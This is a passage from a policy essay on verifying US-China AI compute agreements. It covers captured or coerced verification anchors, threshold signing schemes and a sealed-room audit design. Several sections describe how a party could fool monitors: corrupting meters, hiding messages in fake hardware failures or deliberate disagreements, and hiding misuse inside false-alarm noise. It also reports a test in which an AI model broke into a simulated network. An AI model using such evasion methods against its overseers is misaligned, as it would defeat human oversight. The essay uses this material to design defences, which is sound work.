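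An anchor between rivals should collect only the data it needs to check the agreed claim, and should delete raw measurements once both sides have finished with them. But if inspectors later develop a new test for cheating, they can't apply it to the deleted data. It is also hard to prove that a rival has deleted every copy.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not publicly agreed to verify anything. According to Asia Society, China announced a new AI dialogue as a result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. An earlier dialogue met in Geneva in 2024 but did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society says this was partly because it was staffed by diplomats and generalists, who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

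In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

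The U.S. and China don't yet use the same name for their AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference may only reflect President Trump's dislike of the term AI, but an inspectorate would need an exact definition of the systems it covered.

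An incident channel needs no independent anchor, because the government that sends an alert is reporting on itself and the other government decides whether to believe it. The channel could still help the two countries prepare for verification, since they would have to agree on what to report and whom to contact.

On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve researchers, several of them Chinese. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Roughly, oversight comes from auditors and inspectors, proof comes from cryptographic records and zero-knowledge proofs, and infrastructure means chips, cables and meters. A combination would suit rivals, because an inspector can look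 for a hidden cable while a proof protects the model from the inspector.

The approaches vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues call for more research and testing and for discussions with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools in a way that both trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University site, Dong likewise argues that developers' records need not be left to the developers alone, and supports tests that third parties can repeat.

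Turning these ideas into an institution would take time even with political support. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to combine expert channels, political oversight and limited confidence-building measures instead of relying on a single treaty. The next exchange was due in November, but as of 17 November the US and Chinese governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or how serious an incident must be for one side to alert the other.

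## What happens when an anchor is captured or coerced?

An inspectorate or public log that could settle a dispute between the United States and China would be an obvious target for both governments. Such an anchor could fail in six ways:

- **Break-in:** an outsider uses the anchor's systems or keys without permission.
- **Secret ownership:** a party with an interest in the findings controls the anchor and hides it.
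- **Compelled false statement:** a government forces the anchor to vouch for something untrue.
- **Compelled silence:** a government forbids the anchor to report what it knows.
- **Withdrawal of service:** the anchor stops work, or the prover shuts it out.
- **Spying:** someone uses the anchor's access to steal secrets, even though its findings may be accurate.

### What a cheater gains

An anchor may vouch for something false after a break-in, a secret purchase or a government order. How much this helps a cheater depends on the anchor's job.

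| Anchor's job | What the cheater can claim | Is older evidence spoiled? | Who could notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date a record | A log written in September existed in March | Yes, if someone has the signing key, unless another source also dated the record | Anyone with an independently dated copy |
| Keep one version | A different compute total for each inspectorate | No, for readers who kept earlier tree heads | Inspectorates that compare tree heads |
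| Identify the device | The declared run used real chips, when it used none | Yes, for all reports that rely on the corrupted key | Inspectors who visit and count the chips |
| Supply a surprise challenge | The records passed a random check, when the prover knew the questions | Yes, but auditors can repeat the check if the data survive | Almost nobody, until someone repeats the check |
| Observe the machine | The chips were idle while they trained a model | Yes, from the day the sensor was corrupted | Someone with a second instrument |

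Nobody can measure last month's electricity use now, so the accurate readings a corrupted sensor failed to record can't be recovered. Investigators may not know which readings to discard, because they often can't tell when the corruption began.

An anchor that withdraws leaves a visible gap in the evidence, which the prover has to explain. Compelled silence is harder to detect, because an inspector who is forbidden to report an undeclared cluster looks the same as one who found nothing. An inspector who spies on the prover gives it a reason, or an excuse, to end the inspections, though the spying doesn't help the prover cheat.

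### DigiNotar and the loss of old evidence

The 2011 break-in at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar shows how an attack can discredit an anchor's earlier work. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of the break-in, reports that the intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the attack.

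On 28 August someone published a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The investigators found several traces pointing to an intruder in Iran.

Investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out others. The intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers and altered their logs, which were generally stored on the servers themselves, so a lack of suspicious entries didn't show that no more false certificates had been issued. The intruder could also have made certificates that looked almost identical to genuine ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

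Browser makers stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including those that Dutch government services used. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, press reports at the time suggested that the compromise might go back to May 2009. If a timestamp authority's signing key might have been compromised for that long, a verifier would have to question two years of tokens.

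### WoSign's false dates and hidden subsidiary

Sometimes the anchor itself is dishonest. Certificate authorities had to stop issuing certificates that used the weak hash function SHA-1 on 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the deadline by reading the start date that the authority wrote in each certificate. The Chinese authority WoSign signed some certificates in January 2016 and dated them December 2015.

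Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* sets out the evidence that WoSign backdated certificates. One certificate was dated 20 December 2015 but contained a receipt from a public log dated 18 January 2016. The receipt has to be in the certificate before the authority signs it, so WoSign must have signed this one at least 29 days after the date it gave. Mozilla put the total at about 67 certificates. It found this kind of proof for three that missed the deadline, and the evidence for the others was circumstantial. For example, 62 certificates were dated Sunday, 20 December, although WoSign had otherwise issued that type almost entirely on Chinese working days.

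WoSign at first denied backdating certificates but later admitted to 64 cases, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group. In its final report, WoSign blamed software faults for some of the 64, described 47 as normal orders, and said nine were harmless because it had issued them on 31 December. Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had knowingly issued improper certificates to get around browser restrictions.

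WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority, without telling browser makers. It later announced an "equity investment" and said the two companies operated independently. Mozilla found that WoSign owned all of StartCom and WoSign's chief executive was StartCom's only director. A verifier that required signatures from two authorities could have accepted these two without knowing that one owned the other.

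In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla announced that it would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October 2016. WoSign could have evaded this rule by backdating more certificates, so Mozilla threatened to end all trust in both companies immediately if it found any. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor, whose audits had not provided the evidence found in the public logs.

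### Crypto AG's secret owners

A hidden owner can control an anchor for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the machines weakened so they could read customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018.

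The reports drew on the agencies' internal histories. Both agencies declined to comment, but US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993.

Switzerland's neutrality had helped to reassure customers, but some became suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested one of Crypto AG's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for about nine months. The company denied that it had rigged its machines. Bühler apparently knew nothing about the arrangement, so interviewing honest employees like him would not have exposed it.

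If an AI verification device had a similar history, the verifier could not trust even its earliest readings, because the corruption would have begun before them. Checking who owns the supplier would help, but the verifier would also need to examine the device.

### Government orders

A government can coerce an anchor that operates under its laws without owning it. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would remove protections from an iPhone used by a dead gunman. The phone would accept the software only with Apple's digital signature, so hiring other programmers would not have been enough. Apple refused, arguing that the order would endanger all its customers. The FBI dropped the request in March after an outside company unlocked the phone, so no appeal court decided whether the order was lawful. A similar order could make a chip maker put its genuine signature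 on firmware that reports falsely.

In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one customer of Lavabit, a small American email service. A court ordered Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private key that protected the connections of all of its roughly 400,000 customers. He gave up the key and closed the service in August. The court had also barred him from discussing the case, so he couldn't tell customers why he had closed it.

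International bodies are harder to give orders to, but their members can replace the leadership. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and confrontational conduct, and pressed for his removal. Bustani said it wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war.

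Member states removed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States, the largest contributor to the budget, had threatened the organisation's funding. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to his post.

The tribunal did not decide whether Bustani was right about Washington's motives, but his removal gave later inspectors a reason to worry about offending a large contributor. Such pressure could make them drop an inquiry, which would leave no altered reading or forged signature for outsiders to find.

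### When inspectors lose access

The prover can also remove an anchor. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaching its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left the country within days.

Iranian officials said the agency and its head, Rafael Grossi, had helped enable the attacks with a biased report. Grossi denied this. He said the report gave no basis for military action and that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Some inspections resumed later in 2025, but not at the bombed enrichment sites. By then the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

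The earlier measurements still showed what Iran had possessed in June, but not where the material went afterwards. A gap in AI monitoring would become serious much sooner, because the 16,384-chip cluster described earlier could do 10^25 operations in under 18 days, and a cluster of 100,000 chips could do them in about three. A prover that wanted such a gap could accuse the inspectors of bias and suspend their access while the parties argued. An agreement would therefore need to specify how long access can be suspended before the other side may treat it as a breach.

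If the anchor also issues licences for the chips, whoever controls it can harm the prover by withholding them. Ansari describes one proposed scheme in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, so a captured licensing office would only have to let the licences lapse. Ansari points out that the IAEA, by contrast, can't remotely disable anyone's nuclear facilities.

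### Spying through the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission, UNSCOM, searched Iraq for banned weapons. Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote camera system and had intercepted Iraqi military communications for three years without the commission's knowledge. US officials said their intelligence support was meant to help the commission find hidden weapons. The commission's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had let any country use it for spying.

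The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and inspections did not resume until November 2002. UNSCOM had borrowed many of its experts from governments, but its successor put inspectors on the UN payroll to make them less dependent on their home countries.

UNSCOM had found and destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and the spying did not make its findings false. But the spying gave Iraq a credible argument for keeping inspectors out, which it could use whether or not it was hiding anything.

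AI instruments could be misused in the same way. A rival's intelligence agency might add a transmitter to a power meter to steal information about a model. The prover would be most likely to notice, since it controls the building and can watch what leaves it. It should therefore be able to examine an identical meter in advance and record everything the installed one transmits.

### An honest anchor that one side disbelieves

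An anchor can also become useless without doing anything wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that on 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, gave two main reasons: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had reportedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The statement did not identify a specific backdoor.

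Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips have backdoors or kill switches and argues that nobody should add them, because hackers could exploit them. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption design with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because a dishonest company would also have denied it, and Crypto AG had denied an accusation that turned out to be true. Congressman Bill Foster later said that Nvidia had privately called chip tracking feasible, Newsroom America reported, and this may have deepened Chinese suspicion. Being able to add a tracker is different from having secretly installed one, but an official who already suspected Nvidia might not be reassured by that.

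In November 2026, Nvidia also came under suspicion in Washington over a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and advocates said the news made new limits on China's access to AI chips more likely (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). A Chinese spokesperson rejected the claim that China had used the woman as a spy (PBS News, *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang*, 2026). Nvidia said that independent directors were reviewing the matter and that it had no reason to believe its secrets or US security were compromised (EconoTimes, *China Rejects Espionage Claim Involving Nvidia CEO as Board Opens Probe*, 2026). Huang resigned on 12 November (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*, 2026).

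Both suspicions could be wrong and still make Nvidia's certificates less useful in a treaty. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. An anchor that catches 90% of cheats and never accuses an honest state reports that all is well. If the verifier fully trusts the anchor, its estimate falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

Now suppose the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has captured the anchor, in which case the anchor would always report that all is well. The same report lowers the estimate only to 12%. If the verifier is certain of capture, the estimate stays at 20%. The anchor may have been honest in all three cases.

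### False accusations

A captured anchor can also frame an honest prover. Suppose the supervisor of the power meter at a site with 16,384 chips sets it to read 10% too high. If inspectors convert electricity directly into chip-hours, about 1.2 million chip-hours a month will appear to be missing from the site's records. At 40% of peak speed, about six months of this discrepancy would look like a hidden training run of 10^25 operations. A dishonest log operator could instead leave out one of the developer's hourly entries and accuse the developer of never submitting it.

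False accusations also weaken deterrence. If an honest state may be punished anyway, it has less to lose by cheating. The deterrence condition given earlier becomes

(chance of accusation if cheating − chance of accusation if honest) × cost of being accused > expected gain

In the earlier example, a 10% chance of catching a cheat was the break-even point. If honest states face a 5% chance of accusation, the break-even point rises to 15%. If the anchor accuses every state, it has no deterrent effect, because cheating no longer makes an accusation more likely.

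An accuser can also feed false evidence to an honest anchor. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The agency examined them with outside experts and announced in March that they were not authentic. This did not stop the invasion, which began less than two weeks later, because the governments behind it had other reasons for going to war.

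The best protection for an honest prover is evidence that the anchor can't produce alone. A log operator can't forge the developer's signature on an entry, and if an entry goes missing, the developer can use a signed receipt to prove that it submitted one. A second meter can expose a false power reading. An agreement could require such evidence before anyone announces a violation and give the accused time to reply. But a guilty prover could use that time to remove chips or delete data, so inspectors would need to secure the site first.

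Capture can also happen within one country. Ansari warns that established AI companies could use central control over computing to hold back competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse it. In either case, a false finding might serve as a pretext for taking away someone's chips.

### Small organisations with valuable keys

Many of the anchors described so far could be small organisations or individuals, such as a timestamp company, a university that cosigns a log or a volunteer who looks after a signing device. Breaking into their systems may soon be cheap. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168. However, the test had no active defenders, the model's safeguards were off and a setup error gave the model extra access.

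At that price, 100 similar attempts would cost $16,800. A real organisation might notice and stop the attack, but a small one is unlikely to have someone watching its network all night. A state could also attack every anchor in an agreement at once, which used to require many skilled hackers.

Storing the signing key in a hardware security module makes it harder to copy but doesn't prevent an intruder from using it. At DigiNotar, staff activated the keys in such a module with smartcards, and an intruder who controlled the servers could issue certificates with any active key. DigiNotar had no records of when staff used the cards, though one card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the break-in.

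A small anchor could keep its card in a vault too if it signed only once a day, with two people present. Hourly signing requires a key that is always available, but the module could refuse to sign more than once an hour and number each statement in sequence. An intruder who controlled the office for three days would get at most 72 signatures, and each false one would use up a number that the genuine record needed. The organisation should also send a copy of its activity log to a computer that the signing system can't alter.

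Small organisations also have a strong reason to hide a break-in, because admitting it could put them out of business. Forty days passed between DigiNotar's discovery of the intrusion and the publication of the google.com certificate. An agreement could require anchors to report a suspected break-in within a day, and could cover the cost of replacing their keys so that reporting doesn't bankrupt them.

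Requiring signatures from several organisations would make a single break-in less damaging, but if they all run the same software, one newly discovered flaw could expose them all.

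## Can trust be divided so that no single anchor decides?

Since a government might capture any one anchor, the parties can require several anchors to agree. Under a threshold rule, a statement counts only if at least k of n anchors sign it. The statement might be a log's tree head, a meter reading or a finding that a site complied. Three numbers show how well such a rule works:

captured anchors needed to forge a statement = k

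anchors needed to block a true statement = n − k + 1

anchors that must sign both of two conflicting versions = at least 2k − n

The last formula holds because two versions need 2k signatures, and n anchors can supply only n unless some sign both versions, which an honest anchor never does. If k is at most half of n, the formula gives zero or less. A cheat can then show a different version to each half of the anchors and get both accepted without corrupting anyone.

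The numbers for forging and blocking always add up to n + 1. A rule that makes forgery harder therefore makes obstruction easier.

### Seven anchors and two rivals

Suppose the United States and China each pick three anchors and agree on a neutral seventh. Each country should assume that the other's three anchors will follow orders.

| Rule | Who must a rival capture, besides its own three, to forge a statement? | Who can block? | Who can get two versions accepted? |
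|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | Any one other anchor | One rival's three plus any other anchor | Any one anchor, if the other six split evenly |
| 5 of 7 | Any two other anchors | Either rival's three | Either rival's three, if the other four split evenly |
| Two from each rival's group | Two of the other rival's three | Any two anchors from the same group | One anchor from each group |

When four of the seven anchors must sign, a great deal depends on the neutral one, because a rival that wins it over can forge anything. A dishonest neutral anchor could also sign one version of a record with the three American anchors and a different version with the three Chinese ones.

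If 5 of the 7 anchors must sign, every statement needs a signature from each side, but either side can block any statement it dislikes. The rule also doesn't stop two conflicting versions of a statement from both being approved. One rival's three anchors could sign both versions, then show one version to two of the remaining anchors and the second version to the last two, so that each version collects five signatures. The anchors can expose this by comparing what they signed, as the cosigners of a public log could.

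Requiring two signatures from each group makes forgery hardest, because the neutral anchor's signature doesn't count and capturing that anchor no longer helps a forger. A single rogue anchor can't block a statement, but two from the same group can. The parties could give the neutral anchor another job, such as examining disputes.

### Why independence matters more than number

If a cheat has a 10% chance of capturing each of the seven anchors, and the captures are independent, the chance that it gets four or more is

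35 × 0.1^4 × 0.9^3 + 21 × 0.1^5 × 0.9^2 + 7 × 0.1^6 × 0.9 + 0.1^7 ≈ 0.27%

That figure is far too optimistic if the cheat is one of the rivals, since it already controls three anchors. Under a 4-of-7 rule, it needs only one of the other four, and its chance of getting one is 34%. Under a 5-of-7 rule, it needs two, and its chance is 5.2%. If the rule requires two anchors from each group, the chance falls to 2.8%.

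A shared supplier can undo all of this. Suppose all seven anchors keep their signing keys in the same model of security module, and there is a 5% chance that someone has compromised it. Even if neither rival controls any anchor at the start, the risk of forgery under 4 of 7 is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0027 ≈ 5.3%

This is about 19 times the original risk. Raising the threshold to 5 of 7 lowers the risk only to 5.0%, and adding a hundred more anchors with the same module wouldn't bring it below 5%.

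A treaty could limit how many anchors any supplier serves. If a statement needs five of seven anchors, three failed anchors can block it, so no supplier should serve more than two. The seven anchors would then need at least four suppliers for every critical component. The same limit makes sense for owners, hosting companies and legal systems.

Organisations with nothing in common can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. They then ran each program on a million test cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But far more tests than expected caused several programs to fail at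 once, and some caused eight to fail. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

This matters more now that programs are cheap to write. According to Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), language models have cut the cost so much that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. If rival inspectorates used the same model to write their checking software, their programs might look different but share the same flaw.

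Parties can also divide their trust between cryptographic standards. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system for sharing warhead inventories. The system combines hash functions from the American SHA family and the Russian GOST standard, so neither country has to rely only on the other's cryptography.

### Thirty years of nuclear information barriers

Nuclear arms control researchers long hoped to avoid this duplication by building one instrument that both sides could trust. Before a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors may want to confirm that it is real. Measuring its radiation could confirm this but would also reveal design secrets. A device called an information barrier takes the measurement, keeps the data hidden and displays only "pass" or "fail".

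Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why almost thirty years of work had produced no measurement device that satisfied both the host and the inspector. The host has to be confident that the device can't leak the measurement, and the inspector has to be confident that it contains no hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass. To rule out such a switch, the inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, when the host has the most reason to refuse.

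Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a computer from the early 1980s whose processor has only 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have mapped the processor's whole circuit, and it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s hid a flaw in it to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed. The prototype took two to three minutes per measurement and clearly distinguished two slightly different radioactive sources, which stood in for a real and a fake warhead.

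Other researchers designed measurements without electronics. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, designed a passive sensor, partly because an attacker can alter electronic hardware "below transistor level".

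AI verification can't avoid complex electronics so easily, because an Apple IIe that can compare two radiation readings can't rerun a training step from a chip with 80 billion transistors. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya concludes that researchers should largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states both trust. He cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which left the circuit layout intact and would have been very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey that found no single method of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

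*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that includes a shared data centre, verified by both sides, which would check secret records without revealing them. According to the report, rules on AI data centres could be verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. A shared data centre would need less duplicate equipment, but both sides would have to be satisfied with the same machines.

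### Three computers in a sealed room

Cankaya's alternative is to let each side use computers that the other distrusts. MIRI published his design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, as a working paper in June 2026. The sealed room at the prover's site, mentioned earlier, holds three small computer clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They come from different supply chains and run different software. The verifier already holds hashes of the site's network traffic from its taps, and an audit goes roughly as follows:

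1. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the room over an optical link that carries signals only one way.
2. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation. Optical splitters give all three clusters the same copy.
3. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and applies the treaty's rules. For example, it might check that the prover used an approved model.
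4. The clusters compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If there is no problem, the message might contain only the hashes that passed. If there is one, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.
5. The prover's equipment turns the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which removes any message hidden in the original beam. It can also delay the signal to hide its timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the prover didn't change the result.

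The only parts that both sides have to trust are splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures. These are simple physical components that either side can inspect at short notice.

In threshold terms, this is a 3-of-3 rule. A prover that wants a false clean result has to compromise both of the other clusters and make them produce the same plausible answer. It also risks being caught later, because inspectors can re-examine the committed records with better software. But any one cluster can block a result. A 2-of-3 rule would tolerate one faulty cluster, but it would let the other two release a message that the prover's own cluster had rejected.

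Dividing trust doesn't help as much with secrecy, because one leaking cluster is enough to expose the data. The verifier's machines handle model parameters and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter, so the design needs very tight control over leaks. The room might hold only three racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than a whole data centre.

A malicious cluster can also leak information by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya counts each such event as one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question, but the choice of which check to spoil could convey more. If the room reported each of 1,000 daily checks separately, one deliberate fault could carry about 10 bits. Releasing a single daily verdict would reduce this to one bit. The draft proposes a limit on such faults, beyond which the parties investigate.

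### When honest computers disagree

Even honest clusters may disagree because different chips round numbers differently. Knight and Leveson described a similar problem in software decades ago. In an earlier experiment, programs that did the same calculation in different orders sometimes appeared to have failed. Knight and Leveson avoided this in their own experiment by giving all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers.

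*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to resolve disagreements about a computation without a majority vote. The method is meant for customers who pay several companies to train a model and don't fully trust any of them. Suppose two companies disagree about the result of a run of 100,000 steps. A referee compares hashes of 100 checkpoints from each company and finds the first 1,000-step stretch where they diverge. The companies rerun that stretch and save more checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 10 steps and then to one. The referee then compares hashes of every operation within that step to find the first one where the companies had the same inputs but different outputs, and recomputes only that operation.

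The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model. It accepts the right answer if at least one company is honest, even if all the others have colluded, but it may accept a wrong answer if they are all dishonest. In Cankaya's room, each side's small device could act as referee over that single operation, so neither side would have to accept the other's ruling.

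However, Verde works only if every honest computer gets exactly the same result. To ensure this, Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes different chips do arithmetic in the same order. For a Llama model with about one billion parameters, this added around 60% overhead to training or running it on an A100 chip. A prover would be unlikely to accept that much overhead on a frontier run.

One reader of the low-trust draft objected that exact replay would also be expensive to maintain. A single unpredictable component in the software, or an update, can break it. Developers would bear the cost on lawful and forbidden work alike, which would encourage them to move serious work to unmonitored chips.

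Cankaya replied that most software for running models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that an emulator written in ordinary software can exactly reproduce the results of several types of Nvidia GPU. The prover doesn't have to use slower settings, but must record the details that determine rounding and avoid operations whose order can vary between runs. Most of the extra work falls to the auditors, who rerun only a small sample. The emulator is still an unoptimised proof of concept.

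The critic accepted this answer for inference but not for training. That distinction seems right because exact arithmetic could slow some frontier training runs considerably. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. That would leave a treaty on training runs without its most direct check for some time.

### False alarms as cover

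Exact replay can show that a model produced a given answer, but inspectors may also have to judge whether the answer broke the rules. Cankaya would give much of this work to AI inspectors inside the sealed room. Two readers of his draft objected that the AI inspectors would raise many false alarms. If the verifier had learned to ignore the alarms, a prover might not have to avoid detection.

Suppose the room checks 1,000 requests a day and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones, or about 10 a day. A prover that misuses 0.1% of its requests adds roughly one alarm a day, which is well within normal daily variation. If the inspectors know the false-alarm rate exactly, the extra alarms would stand out after about three months. If they know it only to within 10%, the extra alarms might never stand out, because that uncertainty also amounts to about one alarm a day.

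More sampling wouldn't solve this, since it would increase both kinds of alarm. The parties would have to measure the false-alarm rate very accurately on known lawful work, and measure it again whenever the models or the inspection software changed. They could also separate the alarms that depend on judgement from exact checks, such as whether a model is on the approved list. Mismatches in the exact checks should be rare enough to investigate every time. A flagged answer is also easier to re-examine than an odd meter reading, because the prover has committed to the data and different software can assess it again.

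This is a partial answer, and Cankaya leaves the investigation procedure out of this version of the draft.

### How each side can stall

Requiring agreement also lets each party delay an unwelcome finding. The prover could have its cluster reject a correct result, then blame a software fault. The verifier could do the same with its own cluster to keep an honest prover under suspicion.

The design makes such obstruction visible, because missing hashes or results alert the other side and a disagreement triggers an investigation. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be the prover at home and the verifier abroad, so a country that obstructed verification would have to expect the other to do the same with the same excuses. That is a weaker deterrent if only one country has something to hide, because that country would benefit if verification stopped in both.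 Even a short dispute could last longer than a forbidden training run, which might take the 16,384-chip cluster less than 18 days.

### What a dispute rule must settle in advance

Some older systems have a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two independent control programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the automatic control of the flaps and slats, and the crew could still land using backup procedures.

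An AI treaty has no obvious safe default when a verification result is missing. Stopping the chips punishes a prover that may be honest, while letting them run may help a cheat. The parties therefore have to decide what happens in the meantime. The prover will want to block findings if a missing result counts as compliance, and the verifier will want to block them if it counts as a violation. A compromise might be to suspend the disputed job but let the site continue work that has recently passed an audit.

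The parties also need to agree on how many errors are normal. Kütt and Glaser note that the two sides would have to negotiate the pass mark for their warhead test, because a strict mark fails more real warheads and a loose one passes more fakes. A limit on hardware failures involves the same tradeoff. If an honest site with 200,000 GPUs averages 96 independent failures a day, it would exceed 125 on only about one day in several hundred. But a limit of 125 would let a dishonest site hide messages in nearly 30 fake failures on an average day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests that the device on the outgoing link could add random failures, so that a dishonest site couldn't be sure its messages got through.

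An investigation needs deadlines and a fixed order of steps. For the 16,384-chip cluster, the parties might agree to preserve the disputed data at once and repeat the check on all three clusters within a day. If the results still differed, the parties could trace the difference to one operation and swap in spare hardware by day three. Human inspectors could arrive by day seven and report by day 14. The parties would also have to agree beforehand on what happens if one of them misses a deadline, since otherwise they would argue over each missed date.

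Letting the third party settle the dispute would make it a single deciding anchor again, with all the risks of capture. As in test-ban monitoring, both governments could instead receive the same signed facts, including which operation failed and which cluster computed it incorrectly, and respond under terms they had agreed beforehand.

Finally, the rule has to cover replacing anchors that fail or lose the parties' trust. Each rival can choose new members for its own group, but neither should be able to fill the neutral seat alone. Otherwise, under a 4-of-7 threshold, a rival could accuse the neutral anchor of bias, appoint a friendlier one and gain the fourth signature needed for a forgery.

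## How do the complete proposals compare, and which anchors does each depend on?

The sealed room in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* checks records from a site that already has taps on its cables. A complete system also has to find the chips, deal with sites that have no taps and connect the findings to a rule. Five proposals from 2024 to 2026 attempt this. The most modest would audit individual companies, while the most ambitious is part of a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

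### An audit of one company's compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide up their computing power. A company that slowed down its research could then prove it to competitors and the public. The process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, it also records the code and datasets.
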